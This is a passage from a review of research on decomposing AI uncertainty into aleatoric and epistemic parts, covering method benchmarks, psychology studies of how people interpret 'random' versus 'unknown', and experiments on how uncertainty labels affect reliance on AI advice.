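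The epistemic estimates also tend to miss errors that all the models share. If every model in an ensemble fits a straight line to a curved relationship, they can agree closely and all be wrong. Wizgall and colleagues count this error as epistemic because a better model would remove it. Every method did worse against that stricter standard.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether the epistemic estimates could detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained the models on white wines, then tested them on a mixture of white and red. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random red wine gets a higher epistemic score than a random white one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ensemble scored 0.97 and dropout scored 0.94, but red wines differ so much from white ones in their chemistry that simple distance from the training data scored 0.98. When they kept only red and white wines at similar distances,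 the ensemble fell to 0.67, the best result of any method, and dropout fell to 0.53. The remaining wines could still be distinguished by colour, since a classifier trained on both colours scored 0.95.

Results on photographs also depend on the test. Of the methods Mucsányi and colleagues tested, the Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting blurred or otherwise corrupted images when the corruptions were as strong as those they had tuned it on. It lost this advantage when the corruptions were one level stronger.

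Researchers usually use disagreement among people who label the same image as a proxy for the true aleatoric uncertainty in a photograph. Almost all the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement. People can also disagree because some of them are careless, so even a perfect estimate of ambiguity would not reach a correlation of 1.

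### Training a system on human disagreement

A system can directly learn to predict disagreement among people. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for text. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a few features that people can understand and then bases its answer on them. For a restaurant review, the features are food quality, service quality, ambiance and noise level, and the answer is the overall sentiment.

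Five small networks each estimate the probability of a feature, for example that the service was good. The lowest and highest estimates form an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, which statisticians call a *credal set*. The variance among the five estimates is the epistemic score. A separate output, trained on how often human annotators marked a feature as "unknown", gives the aleatoric score. Because different parts of the system produce the two scores, one can change without the other.

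On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score had a rank correlation of up to 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. Most of that gain comes from training on the annotators' marks. The correlation fell to 0.356 without the extra output, and a version that needed no marks reached 0.523. Correlations were much lower on other texts, at about 0.46 for hate speech and 0.20 for emotions in online comments.

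Mukherjee and colleagues also report the system's accuracy for each combination of scores. It was right on 56.6% of reviews with a high epistemic and a low aleatoric score, and on 85.7% of those with a low epistemic and a high aleatoric score. A user would want to know about that difference, but the epistemic score's correlation with individual errors was only about 0.3, and about 0.1 or less on emotions.

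An "unknown" mark also means something narrower than "random". Annotators could not tell the noise level from about three quarters of the reviews, presumably because most reviewers did not mention it. Rereading those reviews would not reveal it, but calling the restaurant might, just as an inspection would reveal the state of the roof.

### Whether the distinction is coherent

Perhaps the estimates do poorly because there is no single quantity for them to estimate, an objection Bickford Smith and colleagues raise in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, and the average entropy in the ensemble formula. They use "epistemic" for the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, the uncertainty about a model's internal parameters,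 or the disagreement term. These quantities coincide in special cases but generally differ, so two words are not enough to distinguish them.

On this view the ensemble formula only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave behind and does not measure either kind of uncertainty. The estimate can be far off when data are scarce. For the person who knows nothing about the coin, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, but the right answer is 1 if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments with little data, assuming that all the uncertainty would eventually disappear would have been more accurate than using the formula.

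Several researchers accept much of this and still keep the distinction, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose survey made it widely known in machine learning. Their paper *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám et al., 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as *regret*, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. It compares fourteen methods on images labelled by many people, and some methods that ranked at the top on one test of epistemic uncertainty ranked at the bottom on another. For instance, a method can do well on a test with unfamiliar inputs by giving an unusual house a high uncertainty score, even if the model prices that house well.

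Their conclusion is that anyone who reports epistemic uncertainty must state which decision it is for. They also prove that the distinction has a definite use once the decision is clear. If a system has to limit both its overall error and its avoidable error, it should abstain when

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic > threshold,

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1, depending on how strict the two limits are. Suppose one case has an aleatoric part of 30 and an epistemic part of 10, and another has the reverse. With λ = 1/2 they tie, because only the total counts. With λ = 0.8 they score 14 and 26, so the system abstains on the second case first. The rule uses the true amounts, which a real system can only estimate.

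Wizgall and colleagues reply similarly, by fixing a definition and testing methods against it. Wimmer and colleagues object to the entropy formula but not to the two concepts. The sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Paplhám and colleagues and Bickford Smith and colleagues both start from a loss and a decision. The objection does mean that a label such as "epistemic: high" can't have the same meaning in every product. A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by making a more specific claim, such as "records of more houses like this one would narrow the range", which someone could check by adding the records.

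### What accuracy a display could promise

None of these benchmarks shows how often a source label would be right about an individual case. The table estimates this roughly, assuming the scores follow bell curves. For a rank correlation, it gives the share of cases that an estimate would correctly place in the upper or lower half of the true values. For the wines, it gives the share that a well-chosen cut-off would classify correctly if half were red. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in every row.

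| What the system estimates | Reported score | Approximate share right |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wines, far from the training data (ensemble) | AUROC 0.97 | 90% |
| The same (dropout) | AUROC 0.94 | 86% |
| Unfamiliar wines at matched distances (ensemble) | AUROC 0.67 | 62% |
| The same (dropout) | AUROC 0.53 | 52% |
| Epistemic uncertainty with known truth | correlation 0.16 to 0.69 | 55% to 75% |
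| Aleatoric uncertainty with known truth | correlation 0.42 to 0.86 | 64% to 84% |
| Human disagreement about photographs | correlation 0.37 to 0.46 | 63% to 66% |
| Human uncertainty about restaurant reviews | correlation 0.785 | 79% |

The last figure is probably a little too high. Mukherjee and colleagues also split their scores into high and low halves and compared them with the annotators' judgments. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. If the halves are equal in size, that means they agreed in about 74% of cases.

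In the worked example, the threshold was 65% when half the cases were unfamiliar and 83% when one in ten was. A warning about inputs far from the training data could meet both thresholds, though a designer would have to confirm this on the product's own cases. Detecting subtler differences would fail both. The other estimates are above or below 65% depending on the method and the data, and only the best aleatoric estimates, in a test with artificial outcomes, reach 83%.

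De Jong and colleagues warn that separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box". For total uncertainty, however, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods were about equally good at predicting whether an answer was correct, and they consider the best ones ready for use. On this evidence, a display could reasonably show total uncertainty and add a warning when a case is far from the training data. Users still could not assume that a case without a warning is familiar to the system, or that uncertainty labeled "random" cannot be reduced with more information.

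## Psychological experiments: how lay people think about "random" and "unknown"

Even a label that is always right can help only users who understand it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have proposed several ways people without statistical training might distinguish randomness from missing knowledge. Their experiments mostly concern people's own judgments and the words of human speakers, and rarely advice from a machine. People seem to treat a trivia question differently from the roll of a die, but there is much less reason to think they would separate randomness from missing knowledge within a single forecast.

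### The claim that people separate the two

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, claim that people intuitively tell two kinds of uncertainty apart. They introduce the claim with Barack Obama's 2011 decision to order a raid on a compound in Pakistan without being certain that Osama bin Laden was there. Obama called it "a 55/45 situation", and he also worried that something would go wrong during the operation. Bin Laden either was or was not in the compound, and better intelligence could have settled the matter, but the raid itself might have succeeded on one night and failed on another.

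According to Fox and Ülkümen, people facing epistemic uncertainty think about the single case, treat a probability as confidence in their own knowledge, and look for causes and patterns. People facing aleatory uncertainty think about a class of similar events, treat a probability as a frequency, and try to work out how often each outcome occurs. Most events involve some of both, and people can disagree about how much of each.

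The best evidence comes from situations where the odds are the same but people behave differently. In a 2006 study by Robinson and colleagues, described by Fox and Ülkümen, children aged four to six predicted whether a block from a bag would be orange or green by placing trays under doors of those colours. Most children put a tray under each door when the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but chose a single door when the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. A tray under each door would have covered both colours in either case, so the children who thought the colour was settled gave up that protection to guess.

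Adults show a similar difference. Brun and Teigen found in 1990 that people preferred to guess a die roll, a baby's sex or a soccer score before the outcome was settled rather than afterward, when they still did not know it. The chance of guessing the die roll correctly is one in six in both cases, so the odds cannot explain the preference.

However, the timing of an event has little to do with how machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty. A system could give the same price range, for the same reasons, for a house that sold yesterday and an identical one that will sell tomorrow. A buyer might still see the first price as knowable and the second as partly random.

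Beliefs about randomness can also change how people search for information. Suppose one of two buttons pays out 70% of the time and the other pays out the remaining 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time. Many people instead divide their presses in roughly the same proportions as the payouts, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They may be looking for a pattern. Fox and Ülkümen cite a 2007 experiment by Schul and colleagues in which people were more likely to stick with the better option if they learned that the target was placed by chance than if they learned that it was placed by someone with a reason to deceive them. This suggests that the word "chance" can stop people from searching for a pattern that isn't there, although the experiment compared chance with a deceptive opponent, which is quite different from a system that lacks data.

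Fox and Ülkümen treat the two kinds of uncertainty as independent dimensions. They measure aleatory uncertainty by the entropy of a person's probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty by asking how knowledgeable the person feels. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 1/2 has the maximum of both, but the ensemble formula classes most of that person's uncertainty as aleatoric. So psychologists and machine-learning researchers can use the same two words for different quantities.

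The framework also offers an explanation for *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the colour. Fox and Ülkümen see this as reluctance to bet when people lack knowledge. The preference shrank or disappeared when separate groups each priced a bet on only one of the urns, so users might react less to a label for one source of uncertainty if they never see the label for the other.

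### A scale for how knowable an event seems

Researchers measure these perceptions with the *Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale*. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of ten statements about an event, for example that it "is in principle knowable in advance" or "is something that has an element of randomness".

In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) gave the scale to 154 students in Los Angeles. The students rated whether they would marry by the age of 30 as fairly random (5.70) and not very knowable (3.15). Their ratings of whether the temperature would reach 65 degrees Fahrenheit the following Tuesday were above the midpoint for both random (4.86) and knowable (5.17). People can therefore see one event as both random and knowable. For most events, students who gave higher ratings for random gave slightly lower ratings for knowable, but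 the correlations were not statistically significant.

The scale measures how people classify an event, not how much knowledge is missing. Whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is equally knowable for a geographer who knows the answer and a child who has never heard of either river. A system's epistemic uncertainty is more like the child's ignorance. An AI can have plenty of data about a knowable question or very little, so a high "knowable" rating does not show that people understand how much the system has yet to learn.

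### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

Ülkümen and colleagues argue that people distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in everyday language, saying "I am 80% sure" when they are thinking about their own knowledge and "I think there is an 80% chance" when they are thinking about randomness. If users interpret an AI's wording the same way, a display that reports only total uncertainty may accidentally suggest where that uncertainty comes from.

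The first test used 965 statements from *New York Times* articles published in 2008 and 2009. Of these, 361 contained "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 contained "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability". Speakers used words from the "chance" group for 71% of future events and 45% of past ones. They also used these words for 69% of events they had no control over and 21% of events they had some influence over.

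The basis of the prediction also mattered. The "chance" words appeared in 94% of statements based on calculation or logic, and in 51% of those based on intuition or on no stated source. However, the calculation group had only 33 statements. The sample also excluded predictions by machines and algorithms, so it does not show how people describe an AI's forecasts. If the pattern did extend to machines, "chance" would be the natural word, since an AI calculates. But AI displays often report a "confidence" instead, as the pneumonia mock-ups did.

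The students who rated events on the scale also chose which of the two wordings sounded more natural for each event. Each extra point on the "knowable" ratings raised the share choosing "sure" by about three percentage points, and each extra point on the "random" ratings lowered it by about two. These effects are small, since even moving the full six points up the "knowable" scale would add only about 18 percentage points. Students also preferred "sure" for events they thought likely, choosing it in just over 60% of cases when they gave the event a probability above 50% and in about a third of the others. So "sure" seems to express a high probability at least as much as a particular source of uncertainty.

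The effect of a display depends partly on what people infer from its wording. Ülkümen and colleagues tested such inferences with 128 students. Each student read pairs of statements in which two speakers gave the same probability for the same event, one using "sure" and the other "chance", and then matched the speakers to possible reasons. In one pair, Derek is "90% sure" that Chip wore a vest last week, while Lyle thinks there is "a 90% chance" that he did. Of the 105 students in the main analysis, 92% decided that Derek had seen Chip that week and that Lyle was thinking about how often Chip wears vests. For a pair about two doctors giving a diagnosis, only 62% made the expected match. On average, the students matched 7.8 of the ten pairs as predicted, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

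The design probably made the difference in wording more noticeable than it would be in a product. Students saw both versions side by side and had to match each reason to a speaker, while the user of an AI system normally sees one version and has no reason to think about the other.

A later study found a much weaker effect on listeners. In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) responded to two psychologists who had argued that the difference between "I am certain" and "it is certain" may matter more than the choice between "certain" and "probability". Fox and Ülkümen asked 192 people to rate eight sentences, each giving rain an 80% probability. Changing "I am" or "I think" to "it is" or "there is" moved ratings by 0.99 points on a four-point scale from personal opinion to objective fact. Changing "sure" or "certain" to "chance" or "probability" moved ratings by only 0.13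 points on a different four-point scale, from reasoning about the current signs to reasoning about how often it rains after such signs. Fox and Ülkümen caution that the two scales may not be comparable, but 0.13 points is still a small shift for people who read every version.

The word "sure" could also suggest the opposite of what a designer intends. Listeners thought that Derek was "sure" because he had seen Chip, so the word implied knowledge of the particular case. If an AI with data on few similar houses reported "I am 60% sure of this price", a buyer might think that it had detailed information about her house. A designer who wants to tell users that knowledge is missing would do better to say so directly.

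Wording might also affect how persuasive advice is. Ülkümen and colleagues describe unpublished work in which most people would rather submit an essay to a journal whose editor was "80% sure" of publishing it than to a similar journal whose editor saw "an 80% chance". The preference was much weaker when the estimates came from mail clerks. If users see an AI as an expert, "sure" might increase reliance without improving the advice, although none of these studies tested advice from an AI.

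Wording can also affect the user's own estimate. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to imagine a friend called Tom and judge whether he had worn a cap the day before. One clue was a vague or clearer memory that he had worn it, and the other was how often he wears one. The strength of the memory affected answers more among students who completed "I am __% sure", while the frequency affected them more among those who completed "there is a __% chance". The average answers did not differ reliably between the two wordings. The same effect could occur in an experiment on AI advice, where participants asked how "sure" they are may give less weight to an AI's statistics than those asked to estimate a "chance".

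### Bolder judgments about events that seem knowable

People also give more extreme probabilities for questions that seem knowable. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, participants claimed complete certainty in 25% of their answers to trivia questions but in only 1.3% of their predictions about basketball games. The two tasks differ in many ways, so in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (2017), Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen tried to change how random a single event seemed.

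In one experiment, 75 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning each of three upcoming professional games. One group read only the date of each game, such as the Chicago Bulls playing the Detroit Pistons on March 21st. The other group also read the dates of two other games between the same teams, which was meant to make them think of the game as one of a series. The first group gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning on March 21st, and the second gave them 63%. Across the three games, the second group's answers were on average 4 to 7 percentage points closer to 50%.

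The difference was statistically significant, though with a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. But the groups did not differ significantly when they rated how knowable a typical basketball game is. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that the question was too general or the shortened scale too crude. The extra dates may instead have worked in some other way, such as by reminding fans that the weaker team sometimes wins.

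People also differ in how knowable they think the same games are. In a survey of 150 college basketball fans, each extra point towards "knowable" on the scale was associated with probability estimates 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. All the fans knew each team's official ranking, so differences in that information could not explain the result.

More extreme answers might simply mean that people see one side as much stronger. To separate this from the effect of knowability, Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked people to rate the strength of each side. They then estimated a number k from the formula

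odds of A against B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k.

If k is 0, people answer 50% regardless of the evidence. As k rises, the same difference in strength produces a more extreme probability. Suppose someone rates one city as twice as warm as another. With k = 1, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 67%. With k = 2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%.

In one experiment, 199 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer on average over the previous year, and which had been warmer on one arbitrary day. The estimated k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. At these values, a city that seems twice as warm as the other is judged about 82% likely to have been warmer over the year and 74% likely to have been warmer on the day. The difference is sensible because a cold city can have an unusually warm day.

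Another experiment kept the question the same. 100 students tried to predict whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. Half were told that the sequence had a pattern, and the other half that a computer generated it at random. All of them then estimated which of two cities would be warmer on the following July 1st. Students who had searched for a pattern had a k of 1.44, compared with 0.97 for those told the sequence was random. If one city seems twice as warm as the other, these values correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 66% that it will be warmer.

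This second experiment comes closest of the set to testing source labels, because only the description of the uncertainty changed. However, the description applied to an unrelated task. The table compares its effect with those of two larger changes. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined both halves of the scale into one rating, so a higher number means an event seems more knowable and less random.

| Comparison | Knowability rating | Average distance from 50% |
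|---|---|---|
| Size of two US states / result of a soccer match | 6.45 / 2.40 | 29 / 10 points |
| Same cities, yearly average / one arbitrary day | 4.96 / 4.35 | 30 / 25 points |
| Same weather question, after "pattern" / after "random" | 4.38 / 4.28 | 21 / 18 points |

Ratings vary widely with the topic of the question, but the instructions about patterns and randomness barely changed them. The difference between the ratings in the last row was not statistically significant, though the items about randomness did differ when Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed them separately. The three-point difference in distance from 50% was significant only on a one-tailed test.

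Bolder judgments were not more accurate overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues scored people by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. Suppose two people always pick the same favourites, but one gives them 70% and the other 90%. If the favourites win 90% of the time, the bolder person has the better average score (0.09 against 0.13). If they win only 60% of the time, the more cautious person does better (0.25 against 0.33). In the data, seeing events as "knowable" likewise tended to help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

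These findings raise the possibility that an epistemic label on an AI display would have two opposite effects. A buyer who reads that the system has data on few similar houses has a good reason to trust its estimate less. But the label also implies that the price is knowable, which might make her more confident in her own guess. That could improve her decision if she knows the local market, but if she also has little information about such houses, she would be replacing a poor estimate with an overconfident one.

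The second effect may be weaker among users who feel ignorant. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, seeing an event as knowable seemed to raise k mainly among people who said they were knowledgeable. They treat this result as tentative because it relies on a single question about knowledge. People often consult an AI because they know little, so a label might affect them less than it would affect experts.

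### Investors and the decision to seek advice

Asking for help is closer to the decisions that source labels should improve. *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* found that investors who see the stock market as more knowable are more likely to seek expert advice. They also respond more to available information when deciding whether to invest. Ülkümen and colleagues cite a related working paper in which such investors also traded more often and spread their money across fewer investments.

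These responses fit the theory of when information is valuable. An investor who thinks that prices depend on discoverable facts has a reason to pay for research, while one who thinks that they move at random should skip the research and diversify to limit losses. But each response makes sense only if the belief behind it is correct. If the market is mostly random, frequent trading wastes money.

An epistemic label on an AI's estimate might likewise lead users to consult an expert, which helps only if the expert has more information than the system. The investors' beliefs were about the market itself, and someone who thinks the market is knowable can expect a good adviser to know more about it. A label describes only the information one system has. A home buyer who reads that the AI had data on few similar houses doesn't learn whether the local estate agent knows of more.

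### Whether the distinction survives within one forecast

The strongest reason to doubt that users would distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty comes from *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty*, which gave 185 people choices with low or high epistemic uncertainty and low or high aleatory uncertainty. Some choices were written scenarios and others were lotteries for real money. People's perceptions of the two kinds were strongly correlated, and both were also correlated with a general sense of uncertainty.

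When people learned about the options from experience, they perceived less of both kinds of uncertainty. This could mean people mostly report a single overall feeling of uncertainty, which falls as they become familiar with a task. But part of the fall in perceived randomness could be reasonable, since someone who discovers that an option pays out every time has learned that it is not random.

This result seems to conflict with the weak correlations among the students in Los Angeles, but those students rated everyday events that nobody had altered, and the correlations compared different students' views of the same event. The newer study varied how much of each kind of uncertainty a choice contained, as a decomposed display does when it gives one house "high" data uncertainty and another "low". It therefore seems the better guide to displays, although lotteries are much simpler than AI forecasts.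 It also found that a two-item measure worked as well as the longer rating scale, and sometimes better. Researchers who test source labels could use such a measure to check whether participants noticed any difference.

Trivia questions and dice differ in ways that two AI forecasts usually do not. Somebody already knows the answer to a trivia question, while the die has yet to land. Two houses for sale with the same price range offer no such clue, even if one range is wide because of random variation and the other because the system has little data. People may also start without a firm view of how knowable house prices are. Tannenbaum and colleagues included a question about whether a randomly selected house in Nashville would cost more than one in Atlanta. Its average knowability rating was 3.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and individual ratings varied widely (SD = 1.53).

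Users would therefore have to learn the source from the label itself. The studies of "sure" and "chance" suggest that a subtle change of wording would not be enough. The strong correlation in the lottery study suggests that many users would read both "high data uncertainty" and "high knowledge uncertainty" as "very uncertain". A full sentence such as "The system has records of few similar houses" might work better because it gives the cause directly, whereas participants in the wording studies had to infer it from a single word.

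## Experiments that tell users which kind of uncertainty the AI has

Very few experiments have told people the source of an AI's uncertainty and then measured what they did with its advice. The two house-price experiments by Holstein and colleagues are the most detailed, and they explained the source with full tutorials rather than a word such as "sure" or "chance". Participants relied less on uncertain advice but reacted similarly to both kinds of uncertainty. In a larger experiment on health insurance costs, participants reacted more strongly to randomness than to missing knowledge.

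### One price range with two possible labels

Holstein and colleagues recruited 80 US residents online for their first experiment. A tutorial taught half about "data uncertainty" and the other half about "knowledge uncertainty". It explained where that kind of uncertainty comes from, how to reduce it and what it means for the AI's advice. Participants then had up to two attempts at a comprehension test, and only those who answered every question correctly continued.

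Each participant valued 12 houses. They made a first estimate, saw the AI's price range with its label, and could then revise their estimate. The average uncertainty was almost the same in the two groups (44% and 45%), so the label and its tutorial were the main difference between them.

Holstein and colleagues simulated the advice. Each of 120 houses had an uncertainty level between 3% and 90%. At 3%, a house valued at $100,000 had a range of $97,000 to $103,000. To make the advice imperfect, they shifted the middle of each range away from the true price, in a random direction, by 0.75 times the uncertainty level. At a level of 40%, for example, the middle was 30% too high or too low.

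Participants relied less on the advice when the range was wider (a coefficient of −0.338, p < 0.001). The label had no detectable effect of its own (−0.003, p = 0.95). Reliance fell more steeply with width when the label was "knowledge uncertainty" (by 0.170), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Whether a participant's first estimate lay inside the AI's range made a much bigger difference. The table shows the weight of advice that the published coefficients predict, assuming the regression measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

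| First estimate | Label | Uncertainty 10% | Uncertainty 50% | Uncertainty 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | Data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Outside the range | Knowledge | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Inside the range | Data | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Inside the range | Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

If a buyer's first estimate is $100,000 and the AI's range is $150,000 to $450,000 (50% either side of $300,000), the coefficients predict that she would revise her estimate to about $241,000 under the "data" label and $224,000 under the "knowledge" label. The gap between the labels is larger when the range extends 90% either side, but it would apply to few decisions, because few first estimates would fall outside a range of $30,000 to $570,000.

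These predictions are also imprecise because the sample had only 40 people per label. The 95% confidence interval for the extra steepness under "knowledge uncertainty" runs from about −0.36 to 0.02, so the true effect could be substantial or close to zero.

People can get the low weights in the bottom half of the table without rejecting the advice. Someone who guesses 250,000, sees a range of 150,000 to 450,000 and keeps her estimate gets a weight of 0, because the formula measures movement towards the midpoint. She may have taken the range as confirmation. Wider ranges contain more first estimates, so part of the overall fall in reliance could come from people who thought the range supported their estimates.

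Participants who understood the label could still have ignored it completely, because it did not help them make better estimates. The size of the AI's error depended only on the uncertainty level, so advice with the same level was equally inaccurate under both labels. Participants also could not use the label to decide whether to inspect the house or ask an estate agent, since neither was possible. Their only alternative to the AI's advice was their own guess.

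Participants may also have reacted less to the label because they saw only one. Similarly, people were less averse to unknown odds when they priced a bet on only one urn. The second experiment avoids this problem by showing both kinds of uncertainty together.

### Separate levels for each kind

In the second experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 80 people valued 16 apartments each. Everyone first completed a four-part tutorial on both kinds of uncertainty, with a comprehension check after each part. One group then saw only the AI's price range. The other group saw the same sort of range plus a decomposed display, which rated data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty separately from "very low" to "very high". Each participant's apartments covered all 16 combinations of the two ratings.

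The average weight of advice was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the decomposed display, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.315). Participants varied enough that a comparison of two groups of about 40 could easily miss a true difference of 0.1. The experiment therefore makes a large effect on average reliance unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Among people who saw the decomposed display, reliance fell as either level rose. These are the estimated changes in the weight of advice, compared with a level of "very low", when the first estimate was outside the range:

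| Level | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. The average weight of advice was 0.88 when both levels were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. In the very high case the median was 0, so people ignored the advice completely in at least half of those decisions.

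Participants might have produced this pattern without reading the levels. In the simulation, the total uncertainty was the sum of the two parts, so an equal increase in either part widened the range equally. Someone who looked only at the range would rely less on the AI as either level rose. Holstein and colleagues ran this regression only on the group with the decomposed display. Running it on the other group too would have shown how much of the fall in reliance came from the range alone.

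In an exploratory comparison, when one of the levels was high or very high, people rejected the advice more often if they saw the levels than if they saw only the range. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just short of significant for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues take this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically.

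The extra rejections may have had little to do with the source of the uncertainty. The decomposed display added the words "high" and "very high", which the other group never saw beside their ranges. Someone unsure whether a range is wide might reject the advice just because its uncertainty is labeled "very high". A third group that saw "total uncertainty: very high" would have separated the effect of naming the source from the effect of these words.

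Rejecting advice more often is also an improvement only if people's own estimates were better than the advice. Knowing the source of uncertainty could have helped them judge that in this experiment, unlike in the earlier one, because Holstein and colleagues added to each AI estimate a random error and an error that grew with epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two apartments have equally wide ranges, one mostly because of missing knowledge and the other mostly because of price variation. The AI's estimate would tend to be further from the true price for the first apartment. A user of the decomposed display could have identified that apartment and relied on the AI less.

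Participants do not seem to have done so. If anything, their reliance fell slightly faster with data uncertainty, although the difference could easily be due to chance. They would have had to work out the right response from the tutorial, because the procedure as described gave them no feedback on true prices. Real users who see how predictions turn out might eventually learn that one kind of uncertainty is a better sign of error than the other.

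Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reliance without testing whether it was appropriate. They had the true prices and paid a bonus to the best-performing 10% of participants, so they could have compared the two groups' errors to test directly whether the decomposed display led to better estimates. Without that comparison, neither experiment shows whether it did.

### A conclusion stronger than the results

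Holstein and colleagues conclude in their final section that people who saw only one source "show a more pronounced decrease in reliance for epistemic uncertainty". The interaction behind this claim had p = 0.08, which they correctly call non-significant in the results section, so the conclusion is too confident. In the same section, they call it surprising that the distinction diminished when people saw both sources together.

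The two experiments cannot establish such a change. No statistical test compared them, and they differed in the tutorials, the number of homes, the simulated errors and the way participants saw uncertainty. Even if people responded to the labels in the same way in both experiments, one could produce a p-value of 0.08 and the next a larger one. The data are also consistent with small true differences in either direction.

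Holstein and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a medical system might show only epistemic uncertainty when it encounters a rare condition, so that clinicians consult other experts. The worked example on asking a person is a reason to consider this if the expert knows more than the AI. But participants in the house-price experiments had nobody to consult, so the experiments cannot show whether a label would lead clinicians to seek help or whether that help would be useful.

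The comprehension tests make it less likely that participants misunderstood the terms, which strengthens the evidence that knowing the definitions is not enough to change behaviour. Users of an ordinary product may skip a tutorial and would probably distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty even less. Estate agents might distinguish them more, because they could judge whether they had information about a house that the AI lacked. Holstein and colleagues did not control for participants' knowledge of house prices.

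### A stronger reaction to randomness

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports a different result in an experiment where 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced people's reliance on the AI compared with showing its predictions without uncertainty information, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. Showing either kind also modestly improved people's ratings of satisfaction and usefulness.

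*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment. It has the same task, two-stage design and number of participants, so it should not count as separate evidence. It adds that showing high uncertainty lowered trust and showing low uncertainty raised it, compared with showing predictions alone. Aleatoric uncertainty again had the stronger effect. Neither abstract gives the size of the effects.

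The earlier report makes the later one harder to interpret. If low uncertainty raises trust and high uncertainty lowers it, the average effect depends on how often participants saw each level. An aleatoric display could reduce average reliance more than an epistemic one just because it showed high uncertainty more often. To attribute the difference to the source, an experiment would need to match the two kinds on level of uncertainty and accuracy of advice.

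If the amounts did match, the result would be a reason to worry about source labels. As in the earlier example of combining two house-price estimates, people who know the same facts as the AI should in theory rely *more* on it when its uncertainty is labelled "random" than when it is labelled "unknown". Participants did the opposite, although this could be sensible for someone who knows something about the case that the AI doesn't.

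Participants who read that costs are random may have concluded that the AI's estimate was worthless, confusing an unpredictable outcome with a poor forecast. A forecaster who correctly says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads cannot predict the next toss, but nobody can do better. Other experiments have examined whether people reject algorithms for unpredictable tasks even when the algorithms outperform them.

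The wording is another possible explanation. Asrzad and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as "randomness in the data". A machine-learning researcher would take this to mean variation in the outcomes, but an ordinary user might think the data are unreliable. If participants saw a similar phrase, they may have blamed the AI for bad data. The comprehension checks in the house-price experiments should have caught that misunderstanding, which might explain why those participants did not react more strongly to one source.

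The tasks could also matter. Insurance costs can depend on accidents and sudden illness, so people may have found a warning about randomness more convincing than they would have for house prices. They may also have felt less able to estimate the costs well themselves. Neither possibility has been tested directly, because no experiment has used the same labels and amounts of uncertainty in both tasks.

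The studies disagree less than they seem to. In the second house-price experiment, reliance also fell slightly faster with aleatoric uncertainty. The difference was not significant, but with 80 participants the experiment could have missed a real one. The first experiment tended in the opposite direction. The study with the larger sample might have detected a modest effect that the smaller one missed, or the result might depend on the wording and the task. The evidence does not yet support a general rule about which kind of uncertainty reduces reliance more.

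Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2024), in *Navigating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in AI-Driven Decisions*, described a plan to study people with different levels of machine-learning expertise. If experts also relied less on the AI under aleatoric uncertainty, confusion about the phrase "randomness in the data" would be a less likely cause of the lower reliance.

### Forecasts with a statement of confidence

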